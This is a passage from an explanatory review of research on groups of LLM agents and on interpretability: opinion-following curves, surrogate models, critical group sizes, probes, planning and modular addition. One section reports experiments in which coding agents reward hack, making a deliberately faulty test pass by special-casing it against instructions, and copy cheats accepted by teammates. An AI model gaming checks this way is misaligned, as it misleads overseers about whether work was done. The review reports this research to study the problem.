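2. It shows that agent a shuffled list of the other 49, under random names, with the opinion each one supports.
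3. It asks the agent which opinion it wants to support and records the answer.

The agents had no memory, and the prompt left out the agent's own current opinion. The researchers tested nine models on 100 pairs of opinions. Most pairs were political, such as gun control and gun rights, but a few were trivial, such as pizza and pasta.

Let m be the number of agents supporting opinion A minus the number supporting B, divided by the size of the group. It is 1 if everyone supports A, −1 if everyone supports B and 0.4 if A leads by 35 to 15. For almost every model and pair, the probability that an agent chooses A follows the curve

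P(m) = ½{tanh[β(m + h)] + 1}

where tanh is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1 and passes through 0 at 0. The number β is the majority force, or how strongly the agents follow the majority. At β = 0 they choose by coin toss. The number h is the bias, which is positive if the agents lean towards A and negative if they lean towards B. If β is 2 and h is 0.2, an agent chooses A 69 per cent of the time when the group is evenly split, 92 per cent when A leads by 35 to 15, and 31 per cent when B leads by the same margin.

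The curve comes from *AI Agents Can Coordinate Beyond Human Scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2025), first posted in 2024. The opinions there were meaningless letters, so the formula needed no h. It fitted all ten models except GPT-3.5 Turbo, which sometimes went against small majorities.

Physicists use the same formula for a simple model of a magnet, in which each atom tends to line up with the rest. The resemblance is less surprising because the formula is another way of writing the logistic curve, which statisticians fit to yes-or-no choices of all kinds. Some curve in m was also likely to fit, because the experiment used random names in a random order, so the count was the only thing about the other agents that could consistently affect the answer. The informative result is that two numbers describe the response so well.

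### When a group locks into agreement

Suppose that h is 0. An agent that sees a group opinion of m chooses A with probability P(m) and B otherwise, so its average contribution to the new group opinion is 2P(m) − 1, which equals tanh(βm). The group stops drifting when this matches the current opinion:

m = tanh(βm)

One solution is always m = 0, an even split. Whether there are others depends on β. We can see this by putting a starting value into the right-hand side and feeding each result back in, which treats all the agents as if they answered at the same time.

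| Round | β = 0.8, starting at 0.5 | β = 2, starting at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| 3 | 0.23 | 0.64 |
| 4 | 0.18 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.94 |

With β = 0.8, even a lead of three to one fades, because tanh(0.8m) is always closer to zero than m is. With β = 2, a small lead grows until m reaches about 0.96, or 49 agents out of 50. The value −0.96 is also a solution, so the group could equally well have settled on B. The behaviour changes at β = 1, above which an even split is unstable and the group locks into a large majority.

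A bias makes one of the two majorities easier to reach, but the other may survive. With β = 2 and h = 0.2, the agents lean towards A. If nearly all of them start out supporting B, however, the group settles with about 94 per cent still supporting B. Each agent sees an overwhelming majority for B and usually follows it. If h is 0.3, the same group eventually goes over to A. In general, a group can stay stuck against its members' leaning if β is above 1 and

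|h| < √(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) artanh √(1 − 1/β)

where artanh is the inverse of tanh. For β = 2 the limit is about 0.27.

By this formula, groups could get stuck on more than 60 per cent of the opinion pairs for Google's open model Gemma 3 27B, about 60 per cent for a Gemini 2.5 model and about 30 per cent for GPT-5 mini. De Marzo and colleagues checked the limit by starting groups with 95 per cent of the agents on the side they leaned against. They tested 20 pairs per model, ten times each, and the formula correctly separated the pairs that stayed stuck from those that recovered.

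A group can also keep an opinion it adopted under temporary pressure. A group of 50 Gemma agents leaned towards "gender self-identification" over "biological sex classification". It switched when the researchers added 35 agents that always supported the second opinion, and did not switch back when they left. When the choice was between renewable and non-renewable energy, even 225 agents with a fixed opinion had no lasting effect.

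The agents in the first experiment ended up holding the opposite position to the one each would usually have chosen if shown an even split, so the final result alone doesn't show that they were committed to it. The researchers call this "collective misalignment", meaning only that the group has departed from where it would settle after an even start, regardless of which opinion is better. The percentages also depend on the prompt. Across five wordings, the curve kept its shape, but β and h changed enough to move some pairs across the limit.

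### Replacing each agent with a few numbers

Itkin (2026), in *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, made this approach into a general method for building surrogate models, which are rules with few parameters that stand in for more elaborate agents. Itkin sends a language model a few hundred to a few thousand prompts from a published simulation and fits a formula with 2 to 12 parameters to the answers. The formula then replaces every agent, so a laptop can simulate a group of any size. Itkin did this for eight simulations, mostly with answers from DeepSeek, for a few dollars in total.

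One study simulates commuters who choose between two routes each day and remember past delays. A two-parameter rule brought 16 commuters to within 4.7 per cent of the equilibrium at which nobody can save time by switching routes. The original study reported that most language models came within 10 per cent.

Another is Smallville, a simulated town of 25 agents in which word of a Valentine's party reached 13 of them. Itkin's surrogates spread the invitation to 11.4 agents on average if each agent had about six acquaintances. But that number was an assumption, because the original network of acquaintances was unavailable. Raising it from four to ten raised the result from about 7 to about 19, so the match at six is weak evidence.

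None of the eight reproductions matches a published figure by running the language model that produced it. They show that small rules can generate the same kinds of group behaviour as the original agents, but they don't show that the rules would predict how those particular agents behave.

### A policy with no behaviour in it

Some results don't depend on what the agents do, so reproducing them is no evidence that a surrogate captures the agents' behaviour. Itkin screens for such results by checking whether a policy with no behaviour in it also produces them.

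The main example is EconAgent, a simulated economy in which each household is a language model that decides every month whether to work and how much to spend. The EconAgent paper reports that the simulation reproduced two well-known regularities. One is Okun's law, which says that output falls when unemployment rises, and the correlation between the two was −0.918. The other is the Phillips curve, which says that inflation tends to be lower when unemployment is higher, and the correlation there was −0.619.

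Itkin replaced the households' decisions about work with coin tosses, and the Okun correlation became −0.998, stronger than with language models. Output in EconAgent is almost exactly a linear function of the number of households at work, so unemployment lowers output however households decide whether to work. Okun's law therefore comes from the agents' surroundings, like the turns in the path of Simon's ant, and isn't evidence about the agents themselves.

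The Phillips curve passes because EconAgent's bookkeeping ties wages to the balance between supply and demand for goods, not directly to employment. A strong negative correlation appears if households become more willing to work when prices rise. Itkin fitted the 12-parameter surrogate to a hand-written policy with this response and got a correlation of −0.57. A policy without it gave almost no correlation.

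Itkin then fitted the surrogate to real decisions by DeepSeek, varying whether the model reasoned before answering and how dramatically the prompt described inflation. These are the Phillips correlations for 100 households:

| | Plain description | Dramatic description |
|---|---|---|
| Answers at once | −0.43 | +0.04 |
| Reasons first | −0.73 | −0.66 |

The correlation also depends on the number of households. With a short prompt, it strengthened from −0.34 for 20 households to −0.61 for 500. Someone free to choose the prompt and the group size could therefore get close to the published −0.619 without accurately modelling the original households. The effect of reasoning is better evidence, because it shows that something the agents do changes the economy's behaviour.

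### Where the small rule breaks down

A surrogate that tracks only an average works if it gives nearly the same answer as running every agent and then averaging. Israeli and Goldenfeld's coarse-grained automata must meet this condition exactly. In Itkin's account, the surrogate's success depends mainly on what each agent can see.

| What each agent responds to | Error of a rule that tracks only the average |
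|---|---|
| One figure that everyone sees, such as the inflation rate | Shrinks in proportion to 1/√N as the number of agents N grows |
| A figure shared only within its own community | Levels off, and falls only if there are more communities |
| Its own neighbours in a network | Depends on the shape of the network, and may grow |

If agents remember past events, the small rule has to track their history as well as the present average. The rule can also be wrong if the agents' response is curved, because differences in what they see then don't cancel out. Suppose agents stay at home when a signal is 0 but always go to work when it is 1 or more. If half of them see 0 and half see 2, the average signal is 1 and the small rule predicts that everyone works, but only half do. In Itkin's experiment with DeepSeek's work decisions, an error of this kind stayed at 0.018 whether there were 100 agents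 or 3,200.

Itkin tested the predictions for each kind of perception on 13 sets of answers from models made by five companies. The three central predictions held for 12 of the sets. Itkin recorded predictions in advance but committed them to a repository together with the results, so outsiders can't confirm that the predictions came first.

A surrogate model can also lack the mechanism surrounding the agents. Itkin tried to reproduce the occasional very large price swings in TwinMarket, a simulated stock market. The surrogate traders followed trends and copied one another, as the language models did, but the swings appeared only when Itkin raised the effect of each trade on the price. The agents' answers did not determine the size of that effect.

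Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, show that a rule can fail badly when agents see only their neighbours. They built networks of 1,000 agents, all running a small Mistral model, and told each agent how many of the accounts it followed had shared a political post. Agents shared the post at most 1 per cent of the time when 2 of 10 accounts had shared it, but between 20 and 94 per cent of the time, depending on the post, when 20 of 100 had. A curve that depends only on m would give the same probability in both cases, because 20 per cent of the accounts had shared the post in each.

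The researchers therefore measured the response separately for each combination of the number of accounts an agent followed and the number of those that had shared the post. These measurements closely predicted how far posts spread, including how many initial sharers a post needed to take off. Predictions were badly wrong when the response of the best-connected agents was used for every agent. Measuring the accurate rule took about two million queries per post, at 200 per probability, so the rule contains roughly 10,000 numbers. That is still tiny compared with the network, but much larger than De Marzo's rule, which has two parameters.

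### What sets the critical group size

The 2024 experiments suggested that large groups can't agree. A group of 150 agents running Llama 3 70B kept splitting, and only the smaller fragments, such as one of 25 agents, reached full agreement. In their earlier paper, De Marzo and colleagues attribute this to a fall in β as the group grows.

Their critical size is the largest group that reaches unanimity in a reasonable time, which takes more than β = 1. When nearly everyone agrees, an agent still picks the minority option with a probability of about e^(−2β). A group of N agents will therefore have about N × e^(−2β) dissenters. This number is below one only if

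β > ½ log N

where log is the natural logarithm. The requirement is about 2 for a group of 50 and 3.5 for a group of 1,000. From the measured fall in β, the researchers estimated critical sizes of about 30 for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. The size grew with a model's score on a broad exam of knowledge and reasoning, and they compared it to the limit of about 200 on informal human groups.

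Itkin disputes what the critical size is, putting the threshold at β = 1, where even a stable majority disappears. Itkin attributes a figure of about 50 for Llama 3 70B to the earlier work, but the April 2025 version of that paper uses the stricter unanimity line and gives about 30. For DeepSeek, Itkin measured a steady β of about 1.9 and concluded that its groups have no critical size. With the same β, the unanimity line gives a critical size of about 45. Both can be right, since a much larger DeepSeek group would keep a majority of about 97 per cent but would rarely become unanimous.

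They also disagree about why β falls. Itkin argues that some models lose track of a narrow majority in a long list. When Itkin added the totals to GPT-4o's prompt, β stopped falling. This supports the explanation, though the extra sentence may also have drawn attention to the majority. In another check, Itkin asked GPT-4o only which opinion was more common, and its accuracy did not fall as the group grew. Itkin treats this as support for the explanation, but if the model was reading the same long lists, the result suggests that GPT-4o could find the majority but followed it less when choosing for itself. The 2024 experiments also suggest this, since the models did about equally well on simple counting tasks whatever the length of the list.

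Newer models may not have the problem. In the 2026 study, De Marzo and colleagues measured three models in groups of 20 to 500, and β stayed about the same or rose as the groups grew. The bias h tended to shrink, which would make large groups easier to trap against that bias.

"Critical size" has yet another meaning in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025). Agents met in random pairs, each chose one of two words, and both scored points if the words matched. In small groups either word could win, but above the critical size the same word won every time the group reached agreement. That size ranged from 2 to about 10,000 agents, depending on the model and the words.

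Groups sometimes settled on a word that agents had not favoured at the start. A lone Llama agent, choosing between "straight" and "gay", favoured "straight", but groups of six or more tended towards "gay". An agent's first answer is therefore a poor guide to the group's choice, but its full set of responses predicts the group's behaviour well. Each agent remembered at most its last five meetings, which allows 1,365 possible memories. Flint and colleagues stored the model's answer probabilities for each memory, and simulations that looked up these probabilities closely matched simulations that called the model.

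### How cheating spreads between coding agents

Choosing between two words has no consequences outside the game. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied a more serious choice, whether to reward hack, in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Reward hacking means passing an automated check by exploiting a flaw in it instead of doing the task. Each agent had to solve a programming problem, but one of the tests expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed. The instructions told agents not to write special cases for the tests and to report a task they could not complete. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway, for example by returning the wrong answer for that one input.

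Most experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Agents in teams could open a record of the code their teammates had submitted, with each submission labelled accepted or rejected.

| Situation | Agents who cheated |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 7% |
| In a team, before anyone had submitted work | 33% |
| In a team, with only honest work in the record | 4% |
| In a team, with an accepted cheat in the record | 94% |

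The 33 per cent had seen nobody cheat. Vaid traced their behaviour to a sentence, given only to teams, stating that the system would accept any code that passed the tests they could see. When single agents received that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated. When team agents had an empty record and no such sentence, 4 of 68 cheated.

Rejecting a cheat only partly stopped other agents from copying it. When the record also showed that an audit had later overturned the acceptance, copying fell from 96 to 68 per cent. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw these cheats also cheated. Warnings worked better if the record did not label the cheat as accepted. With one cheater among six teammates, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One warning from an honest teammate reduced this to 12, and two warnings reduced it to 2.

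Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each of which saw the previous work of six neighbours without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents were always honest. When the honest agents stayed silent, cheating among the others rose from 11 to 30 per cent over three rounds. Across the networks, 44 per cent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. Some of that gap could arise without copying, because cheating neighbours and cheating agents both became more common as the rounds went on. The experiments with planted records are better evidence of cause, since they changed only what the agents saw.

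### Would a simple contagion rule account for it?

In simple contagion, each exposure has the same independent chance q of passing the behaviour on, as with many diseases. If a share a of agents would cheat anyway, the share who cheat after seeing n cheats is

1 − (1 − a)(1 − q)ⁿ

Vaid showed agents zero, one or three accepted cheats, so we can estimate a and q from the first two cases and predict the third. With GPT-5.6 Terra, 17 per cent cheated after seeing none and 58 per cent after seeing one, which makes q about 0.49. The formula then predicts that 89 per cent would cheat after seeing three, but 68 per cent did.

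Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) provide a second test in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*. They trained small models until the models learned to tamper with the testing software, then gave other agents 3, 5 or 10 of the resulting submissions as examples. The predictions below for these agents start from the cheating rate after three examples and assume that none would have cheated without examples.

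| Agent | Experiment | Rate after fewer examples | Predicted after more | Observed after more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Vaid, 1 then 3 | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | Vaid, 1 then 3 | 86% | Nearly 100% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Vaid, 1 then 3 | 58% | 89% | 68% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Hu and colleagues, 3 then 10 | 52% | 91% | 85% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Hu and colleagues, 3 then 10 | 69% | 98% | 77% |
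| Claude Opus 5 | Hu and colleagues, 3 then 10 | 15% | 42% | 17% |

Simple contagion predicts too much cheating in every case but one, and in that case nearly every agent had cheated after a single example. The first few examples have most of the effect. This would make sense if an agent mainly needs to learn that a working cheat exists, or that the team accepts it, because further examples would teach it little more about either.

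Complex contagion, in which people need reinforcement from several contacts before they adopt something, fits the cheating data no better. *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents* (Banerjee and Moghaddas, 2026) reports complex contagion in small models that had to accept or decline a claim about the next day's temperature in Boston. Acceptance stayed low until several peers had endorsed the claim, then rose steeply. The claim also spread further in clustered networks, where an agent's neighbours are neighbours of one another, reaching 67 per cent of agents against 43 per cent in random networks. In Vaid's experiment, cheating was less common in clustered networks (26 per cent) than in random ones (34 per cent), but the experiment was too small to establish a difference.

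Contagion can't explain how all the cheating began, either. In each of Vaid's networks, 191 agents were free to choose, and 11 per cent of them, about 21 agents, cheated in the first round after the planted cheat. The planted cheater had only six neighbours, so at most six of these agents could have copied it directly. A further experiment suggests that seeing honest teammates fail can also lead agents to cheat. When agents saw six honest teammates fail the faulty test, 14 per cent cheated, compared with 2 of 314 agents whose record was empty.

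How often agents cheated on a second problem depended on the set-up. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70 per cent cheated on a new problem later in the same conversation, compared with 32 per cent of those whose first record had been empty. In the networks, where nothing was labelled accepted, none of 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem. A rule in which an agent simply becomes infected would have to treat these cases differently.

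The rates also vary between models in ways that no general rule predicts. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in Vaid's experiments, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Claude Opus 4.7 often copied the other kind of cheat, while GPT-5.5 did so less than 1 per cent of the time. What spreads can also change as it passes between agents. When Hu and colleagues passed code along a chain of Gemini 3.1 Pro agents, the justifications accompanying one cheat became more frequent and more persuasive.

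A formula with a base rate, a jump after the first visible cheat, and adjustments for labels and warnings might fit Vaid's results for one model, though Vaid did not fit one. It would have perhaps half a dozen parameters, which would need new values for each model and probably for each kind of cheat.

### What the small rule leaves to the network

Two numbers, β and h, describe how Gemma 3 27B, a model with 27 billion parameters, divides its answers between a pair of opinions. They describe its response to only that narrow question, so they don't show that the rest of the network is idle. Researchers have to query the network again to find β and h for a new pair of opinions. In the Boston experiment, a single scale accounted for 98 per cent of the variation in how many peers it took to persuade an agent. But the agent's place on that scale depended on how plausible the temperature was, and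 the scale contains no information about Boston's weather.

The experimenters also made the small rules possible by restricting the agents' answers. A table of 1,365 probabilities can replace GPT-4o in a game with two words and a memory of five meetings, but it can't do anything else. Agents in actual use, such as those on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, also read one another's arguments and write replies, and a count of opinions leaves out most of what they read and write.

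When a simple rule fits a group's behaviour well, that is no evidence that the group's members are simple. Nor does a complicated group history show that the members have complicated strategies. In Vaid's first experiment, every agent that cheated wrote its own code instead of copying the example. A contagion rule might predict how many agents will cheat, but each agent still needs its neural network to write the code.

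## Experiments that look inside trained networks

Anyone who has a network's weights can run it on an input and record its activations, the numbers its units pass to one another. They can also change some of those numbers partway through and see what the network outputs. Moore's experimenter could do neither with a sealed machine, so these experiments can address questions about mechanism that outputs alone do not settle.

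### Two ways to add on a clock face

Modular addition is a well-known case of one behaviour with two proposed mechanisms. Numbers wrap round after reaching a limit p, as hours do, so 10 + 3 = 1 on a 12-hour clock. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers, the type of network used in language models, to do such sums with p = 59. The networks they compared got every answer right, but the researchers concluded that some used a "clock" method and others a "pizza" method.

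Both methods begin by spacing the numbers evenly around a circle. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) describes this arrangement as a regular finding in studies of this task. With p = 12, neighbouring numbers are 30° apart. The number 10 is at 300°, with coordinates (0.5, −0.87), and 3 is at 90°, with coordinates (0, 1).

The clock method adds the two angles. Since the network has coordinates and not angles, it does this by multiplying them according to a rule from trigonometry:

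x = 0.5 × 0 − (−0.87) × 1 = 0.87

y = 0.5 × 1 + (−0.87) × 0 = 0.5

The point (0.87, 0.5) is at 30°, the position of 1. The network then scores every possible answer by how close its position is to this point. The answer 1 gets a score of 1, its neighbours 12 and 2 get 0.87, and 7, directly opposite on the circle, gets −1.

The pizza method averages the two points instead, which doesn't require multiplying one input by the other. The average of 10 and 3 is (0.25, 0.07), which lies at 15°, half the angle of the answer. The averages of all pairs that add up to 1 lie on the same line through the centre, so the network only has to work out which line the average is on. The areas around these lines look like slices of pizza.

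The average's distance from the centre varies. It is 0.26 for 10 and 3, and 0.97 for 12 and 1. The pizza method multiplies every score by this distance, so the right answer stands out less for 10 + 3 than for 12 + 1. Opposite numbers, such as 1 and 7, average to the centre, where all the lines meet and the method fails. Networks compensate by using several circles, each with the numbers in a different order. When Zhong and colleagues left a pizza network with only one circle, it got 33 per cent of the sums right, compared with 91 per cent with three circles.

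The two methods therefore give the same answers with different scores. In a standard transformer, the score of the right answer depended little on how far apart the two inputs were, but in a version with constant attention it depended strongly on that distance. Attention is the part of a transformer that moves information between tokens, and it can also multiply. The pizza formula accounted for 99 per cent of the variation in the constant-attention network's scores, against 75 per cent for the clock formula. An observer who could see the scores could have noticed the difference between the two networks without looking inside them.

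*On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) casts doubt on whether networks learn the clock method. The researchers downloaded one clock network and one pizza network published by Zhong and colleagues. They grouped the neurons that work with the same circle and plotted each group's activations for every pair of inputs. Adding angles, as the clock method does, would have produced a ring, but both networks produced the same filled disc, as averaging does. Hundreds of newly trained networks gave similar results, and the researchers concluded that the clock method is possible in theory but does not arise in practice.

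McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues had already argued, in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), that the reported methods are versions of a single procedure. The procedure resembles the Chinese remainder theorem. If a number from 0 to 90 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. Each circle in a network similarly narrows the answer to a group of likely candidates, and several circles together identify one. At this level of description, even networks that truly used the clock and pizza methods would share an algorithm.

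The networks in this dispute are tiny, and everyone involved had all the weights, but they still disagreed about the method for two years. Stein and Raidl say full access may not be enough, partly because small differences in the starting weights can grow into large differences in the trained network.

### Reading a feature and changing it

Researchers often use a linear probe to look for information inside a network. The probe is a simple classifier trained to predict something, such as the rhyme of the next line, from a weighted sum of activations. If it predicts well on new cases, the activations contain that information.

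A network's activations may contain information that the network doesn't use. For example, a network might have two units, one holding the number a and the other the number b, and output just a. A probe can read b perfectly from the second unit, but changing that unit's value doesn't affect the output. A powerful probe may also compute the answer itself from other information in the activations. Careful studies therefore use simple probes and compare them with probes given only the network's input.

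An intervention can test whether a network uses information it contains. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, asked Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered Austin. They found activity corresponding to "Texas" partway through the computation, suppressed it and put in activity corresponding to "California", recorded from a similar question about Oakland. The model then answered Sacramento. A memorised link from Dallas to Austin would not explain this change, although the researchers found signs that such a shortcut operates alongside the two-step route through Texas.

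Interventions can also mislead, because a large enough change in any direction may disrupt a network. A good experiment therefore includes random changes of the same size for comparison.

### A puzzle-solving agent that plans

Sokoban is a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto targets. A careless push can leave a box permanently stuck, so it helps to plan ahead. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) examined a network that had learned the game through 250 million moves of practice. The network had no built-in model of what its moves would lead to and no built-in procedure for searching through them. It solved more levels when it had extra time to compute before moving, which suggested planning, but a large set of learned rules of thumb might have produced the same improvement.

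The researchers call an agent a planner if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence its actions. They looked for plans by training probes to predict two things about every square of the 8 by 8 board:

- from which direction the agent would next step onto the square, if it ever did
- in which direction the agent would next push a box off the square, if it ever did

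Each probe received only the 32 activations at the position matching its square. They did far better than probes given the board itself. Their predictions, drawn as arrows, usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

The arrows also changed while the network computed. Routes grew forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, several at a time. In some levels the arrows first formed an obvious route that would not work, then changed to a longer one. When the researchers made the agent stand still for its first five steps, the arrows became better predictions of its later actions.

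For the intervention, Bush and colleagues designed levels with a short route and a long one. Without the intervention, the agent took the short route. They then added the probe's pattern for "never" to the activations for squares on the short route, and its pattern for the appropriate direction to those at the start of the long route. They counted an attempt as a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route. They used 200 levels in which the agent had two possible routes and 200 in which a box did, and intervened on each of the network's three layers separately.

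| Layer changed | Agent's route: probe patterns | Agent's route: random patterns | Box's route: probe patterns | Box's route: random patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 34% | 56% | 32% |
| 2 | 90% | 30% | 73% | 31% |
| 3 | 99% | 28% | 81% | 4% |

The success of random patterns varied greatly between sets, so the averages in those columns are rough. The gap is still wide in most cases, particularly in the third layer, which is good evidence that the agent acts on the plans the probes read. The evidence that it evaluates plans is weaker, since it comes mainly from examples in which a better route replaced a bad one.

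This agent has an internal plan for the whole board, which researchers can read before it acts and alter to change what it does. Its moves alone would not have justified assuming that such a plan existed.

### Rhymes chosen before the line is written

Language models produce one token at a time, so a model could write the second line of a rhyming couplet without choosing a rhyme until the end. Lindsey and colleagues expected Claude 3.5 Haiku to do this. They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

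To see how, they built a more readable substitute for part of the network, with 30 million features in place of its neurons. Many of these features respond to a recognisable concept. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The researchers then suppressed the activity for those two words in the original model and added activity for "green". This changed the probability of the final word when they did it at the line break, but had no effect at other tokens. They also report that the model used the planned word in composing the rest of the line.

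The researchers found planned words in about half the poems they investigated. In the others, the model may have improvised, or the substitute model may have had no feature for the word. The method gave the researchers satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The couplet shows that this model can choose a rhyme in advance, but it is little evidence of how often language models do so.

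In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) tested the idea on three families of open models and showed that probes and interventions can give very different results. They trained probes to predict the rhyming word from activations at the line break. In the largest model of each family, these probes did clearly better than probes at the first word of the new line.

The researchers then copied activations from one poem into another. If the first line ends in "fright", the model might end the next with "night". They replaced the model's activations at the line break with those from a poem with a different rhyme, and counted how often the second line switched to that rhyme.

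| Model | Can a probe read the rhyme at the line break? | Lines that switched rhyme after the best replacement there |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | Yes | 63% |
| Qwen3-32B | Yes | Near zero |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Yes | Near zero |

Qwen and Llama switched rhymes only when the researchers replaced activations at the last word of the first line. Both models apparently refer back to that word whenever they compute the rhyme. The information at the line break may be a copy that later computation doesn't use, like the number b in the two-unit network. Someone using only the probes would have concluded that all three models had a plan at the line break. The 63 per cent figure is imprecise because it comes from only five pairs of poems, with rates from 40 to 90 per cent.

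Even a successful switch doesn't establish that the model writes towards its rhyme. *(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* therefore sets a stricter standard, under which the same internal representation must help cause both the planned word and the words that prepare for it. Some models meet this standard in simple cases. For example, a feature for "accountant" makes a model write "an" instead of "a" beforehand, and removing the feature changes the output. With couplets, models often settle on a rhyme early, but even large ones seldom plan far ahead. *What's the plan?* finds that steering (adding a chosen pattern to the activations) can change the rhyme or the answer to a question in many models. This is evidence that these models prepare for a later word, which is a modest kind of planning.

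All these experiments concern a few words or a small board. An AI agent that spends hours repairing a program might follow a long plan by holding it in its activations, or by writing it in its transcript and reading it back. We can't tell from experiments on couplets which it does.

### Accurate orbits without a law of force

In other cases, researchers have found less inside a network than its performance suggested. For *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on the simulated orbits of planets in ten million solar systems. It predicted positions in new systems almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 means that the predictions account for all the variation.

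Newton's law explains these orbits by a force proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the sun and planet and r is the distance between them. To find out whether the network had learned anything like this, the researchers trained it a little further on examples of the force and had it predict the rest, which it did badly. They then used a program that searches for formulas to describe the forces it predicted. For one sample of solar systems the best formula was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not depend on distance, and each of four other samples gave a different formula. The same program recovered Newton's law from the predictions of a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

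The network behaved like an astronomer who knows that orbits are ellipses and continues the curve. Kepler could predict the planets' motion this way decades before Newton explained it.

This experiment tests what the network learns easily rather than looking inside it, so it can't rule out that information about force was present but hard to use in the new task. Vafa and colleagues chose the method partly because a probe might find information that the network ignores.

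Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, looked inside the original network and found that it had only a rough internal map of space, because it received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate tokens and had to learn which ones were close together. They then trained new transformers on plain numerical coordinates, varying how many past positions each network received. Two positions are enough for Newton's method, since they show where the planet is and how fast it is moving.

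| Past positions visible | How well a probe reads the force (R²) | How well a probe reads the shape of the ellipse (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | About 0.999 | About 0.9 |
| 100 | About 0.9 | About 0.998 |

A network given only the recent past apparently computes forces, while one given a long history fits an ellipse. The ellipse-fitting networks predicted more accurately, because a long history averages out errors, even though their mechanism was further from the physical law. This evidence comes entirely from probes. Nobody has yet altered the force represented inside one of these networks to see whether the predicted orbit changes. An R² of 0.9 also means that each kind of network contains much information about the other's quantities.

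Vafa and colleagues found a similar shortfall in the board game Othello. They trained networks on lists of moves and then had them reconstruct the board. The reconstructed boards were often wrong but allowed the same legal moves as the real ones, so the networks had learned enough about the board for the task they were trained on.

### One picture from two kinds of network

The orbit network failed when its task changed. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) instead compares networks that give the same outputs for every possible input. Each network draws a single picture. It takes a pixel's coordinates and distance from the centre and returns a colour. Running it on every pixel produces the picture, which is therefore a complete record of the network's behaviour.

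One of the networks, which draws a skull, came from Picbreeder, an online experiment in which people bred pictures by repeatedly choosing the ones they found interesting. Kumar and colleagues rewrote the skull network in the layered form of an ordinary network without changing what it computes. They then trained another network by standard methods to produce the same skull.

Each neuron also gives one value for each pixel, so the researchers could display its activity as a picture. These pictures showed an orderly build-up of the skull from parts and symmetries in the bred network, but were a jumble in the trained one. The researchers call the trained network's internals fractured, because a single idea is split into separate pieces, and entangled, because things that ought to be independent affect one another. They compare this to a program full of copied and pasted code.

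In the orderly networks, gradually changing one weight was much more likely to vary the picture in a meaningful way than in the others. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) makes the general point that two internal representations can match on everything anyone observes and still respond differently to an intervention.

The two skull networks are now a clearer example of different mechanisms producing the same behaviour than the clock and the pizza, though they are very different from a language model. Kumar and colleagues present them as grounds for the hypothesis that ordinary training leaves large models with similarly tangled internals, making them worse at generalising, creating and learning new things. The two networks differ in their whole history, so comparing them can't isolate which part of standard training causes the tangle.

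### What a single neuron can tell

A network would be easier to study if each neuron had one clear function. Lindsey and colleagues built their 30 million substitute features because they took the usual view that most neurons have several unrelated functions. This may happen because a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so concepts have to share neurons.

Even if every neuron had one clear function, researchers would still need to work out how the neurons combine. In the modular addition networks, most first-layer neurons follow a simple formula, the sum of one wave that depends on a and another that depends on b. Knowing how individual neurons behaved didn't settle the argument about clocks and pizzas. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues made progress by examining whole groups of neurons together.

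### A test for agency based on information processing

The Sokoban experiments looked for plans about particular squares. Kagan and colleagues intend their condition for agency to apply far more widely, to circuits, brain tissue and software alike. It rests on a division of systems into three classes, according to how they turn an input I into a response R:

- **Class I** reacts to the present input and has no memory. Their example is a simple thermostat.
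- **Class II** has a memory, but the rule T that combines memory and input is fixed.
- **Class III** also changes the rule in response to its own activity.

Leaving out random noise, they write class III as

Rₜ = Tₜ[Iₜ] and Tₜ₊₁ = G(Tₜ, Rₜ)

where G determines how each response alters the rule for the next input. Only class III meets their condition, and even that doesn't guarantee agency.

They illustrate the classes with three simulated devices, each driven by a regularly varying input. On a plot of output against input, the thermostat traces fixed straight lines. A memristor, an electrical component whose resistance depends on the voltages it has received, repeatedly traces the same loop. The third device is a memristor that also adjusts its own sensitivity and baseline according to slow averages of its past activity. Its loop drifts over time, which the researchers take as a sign that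 its rule is changing.

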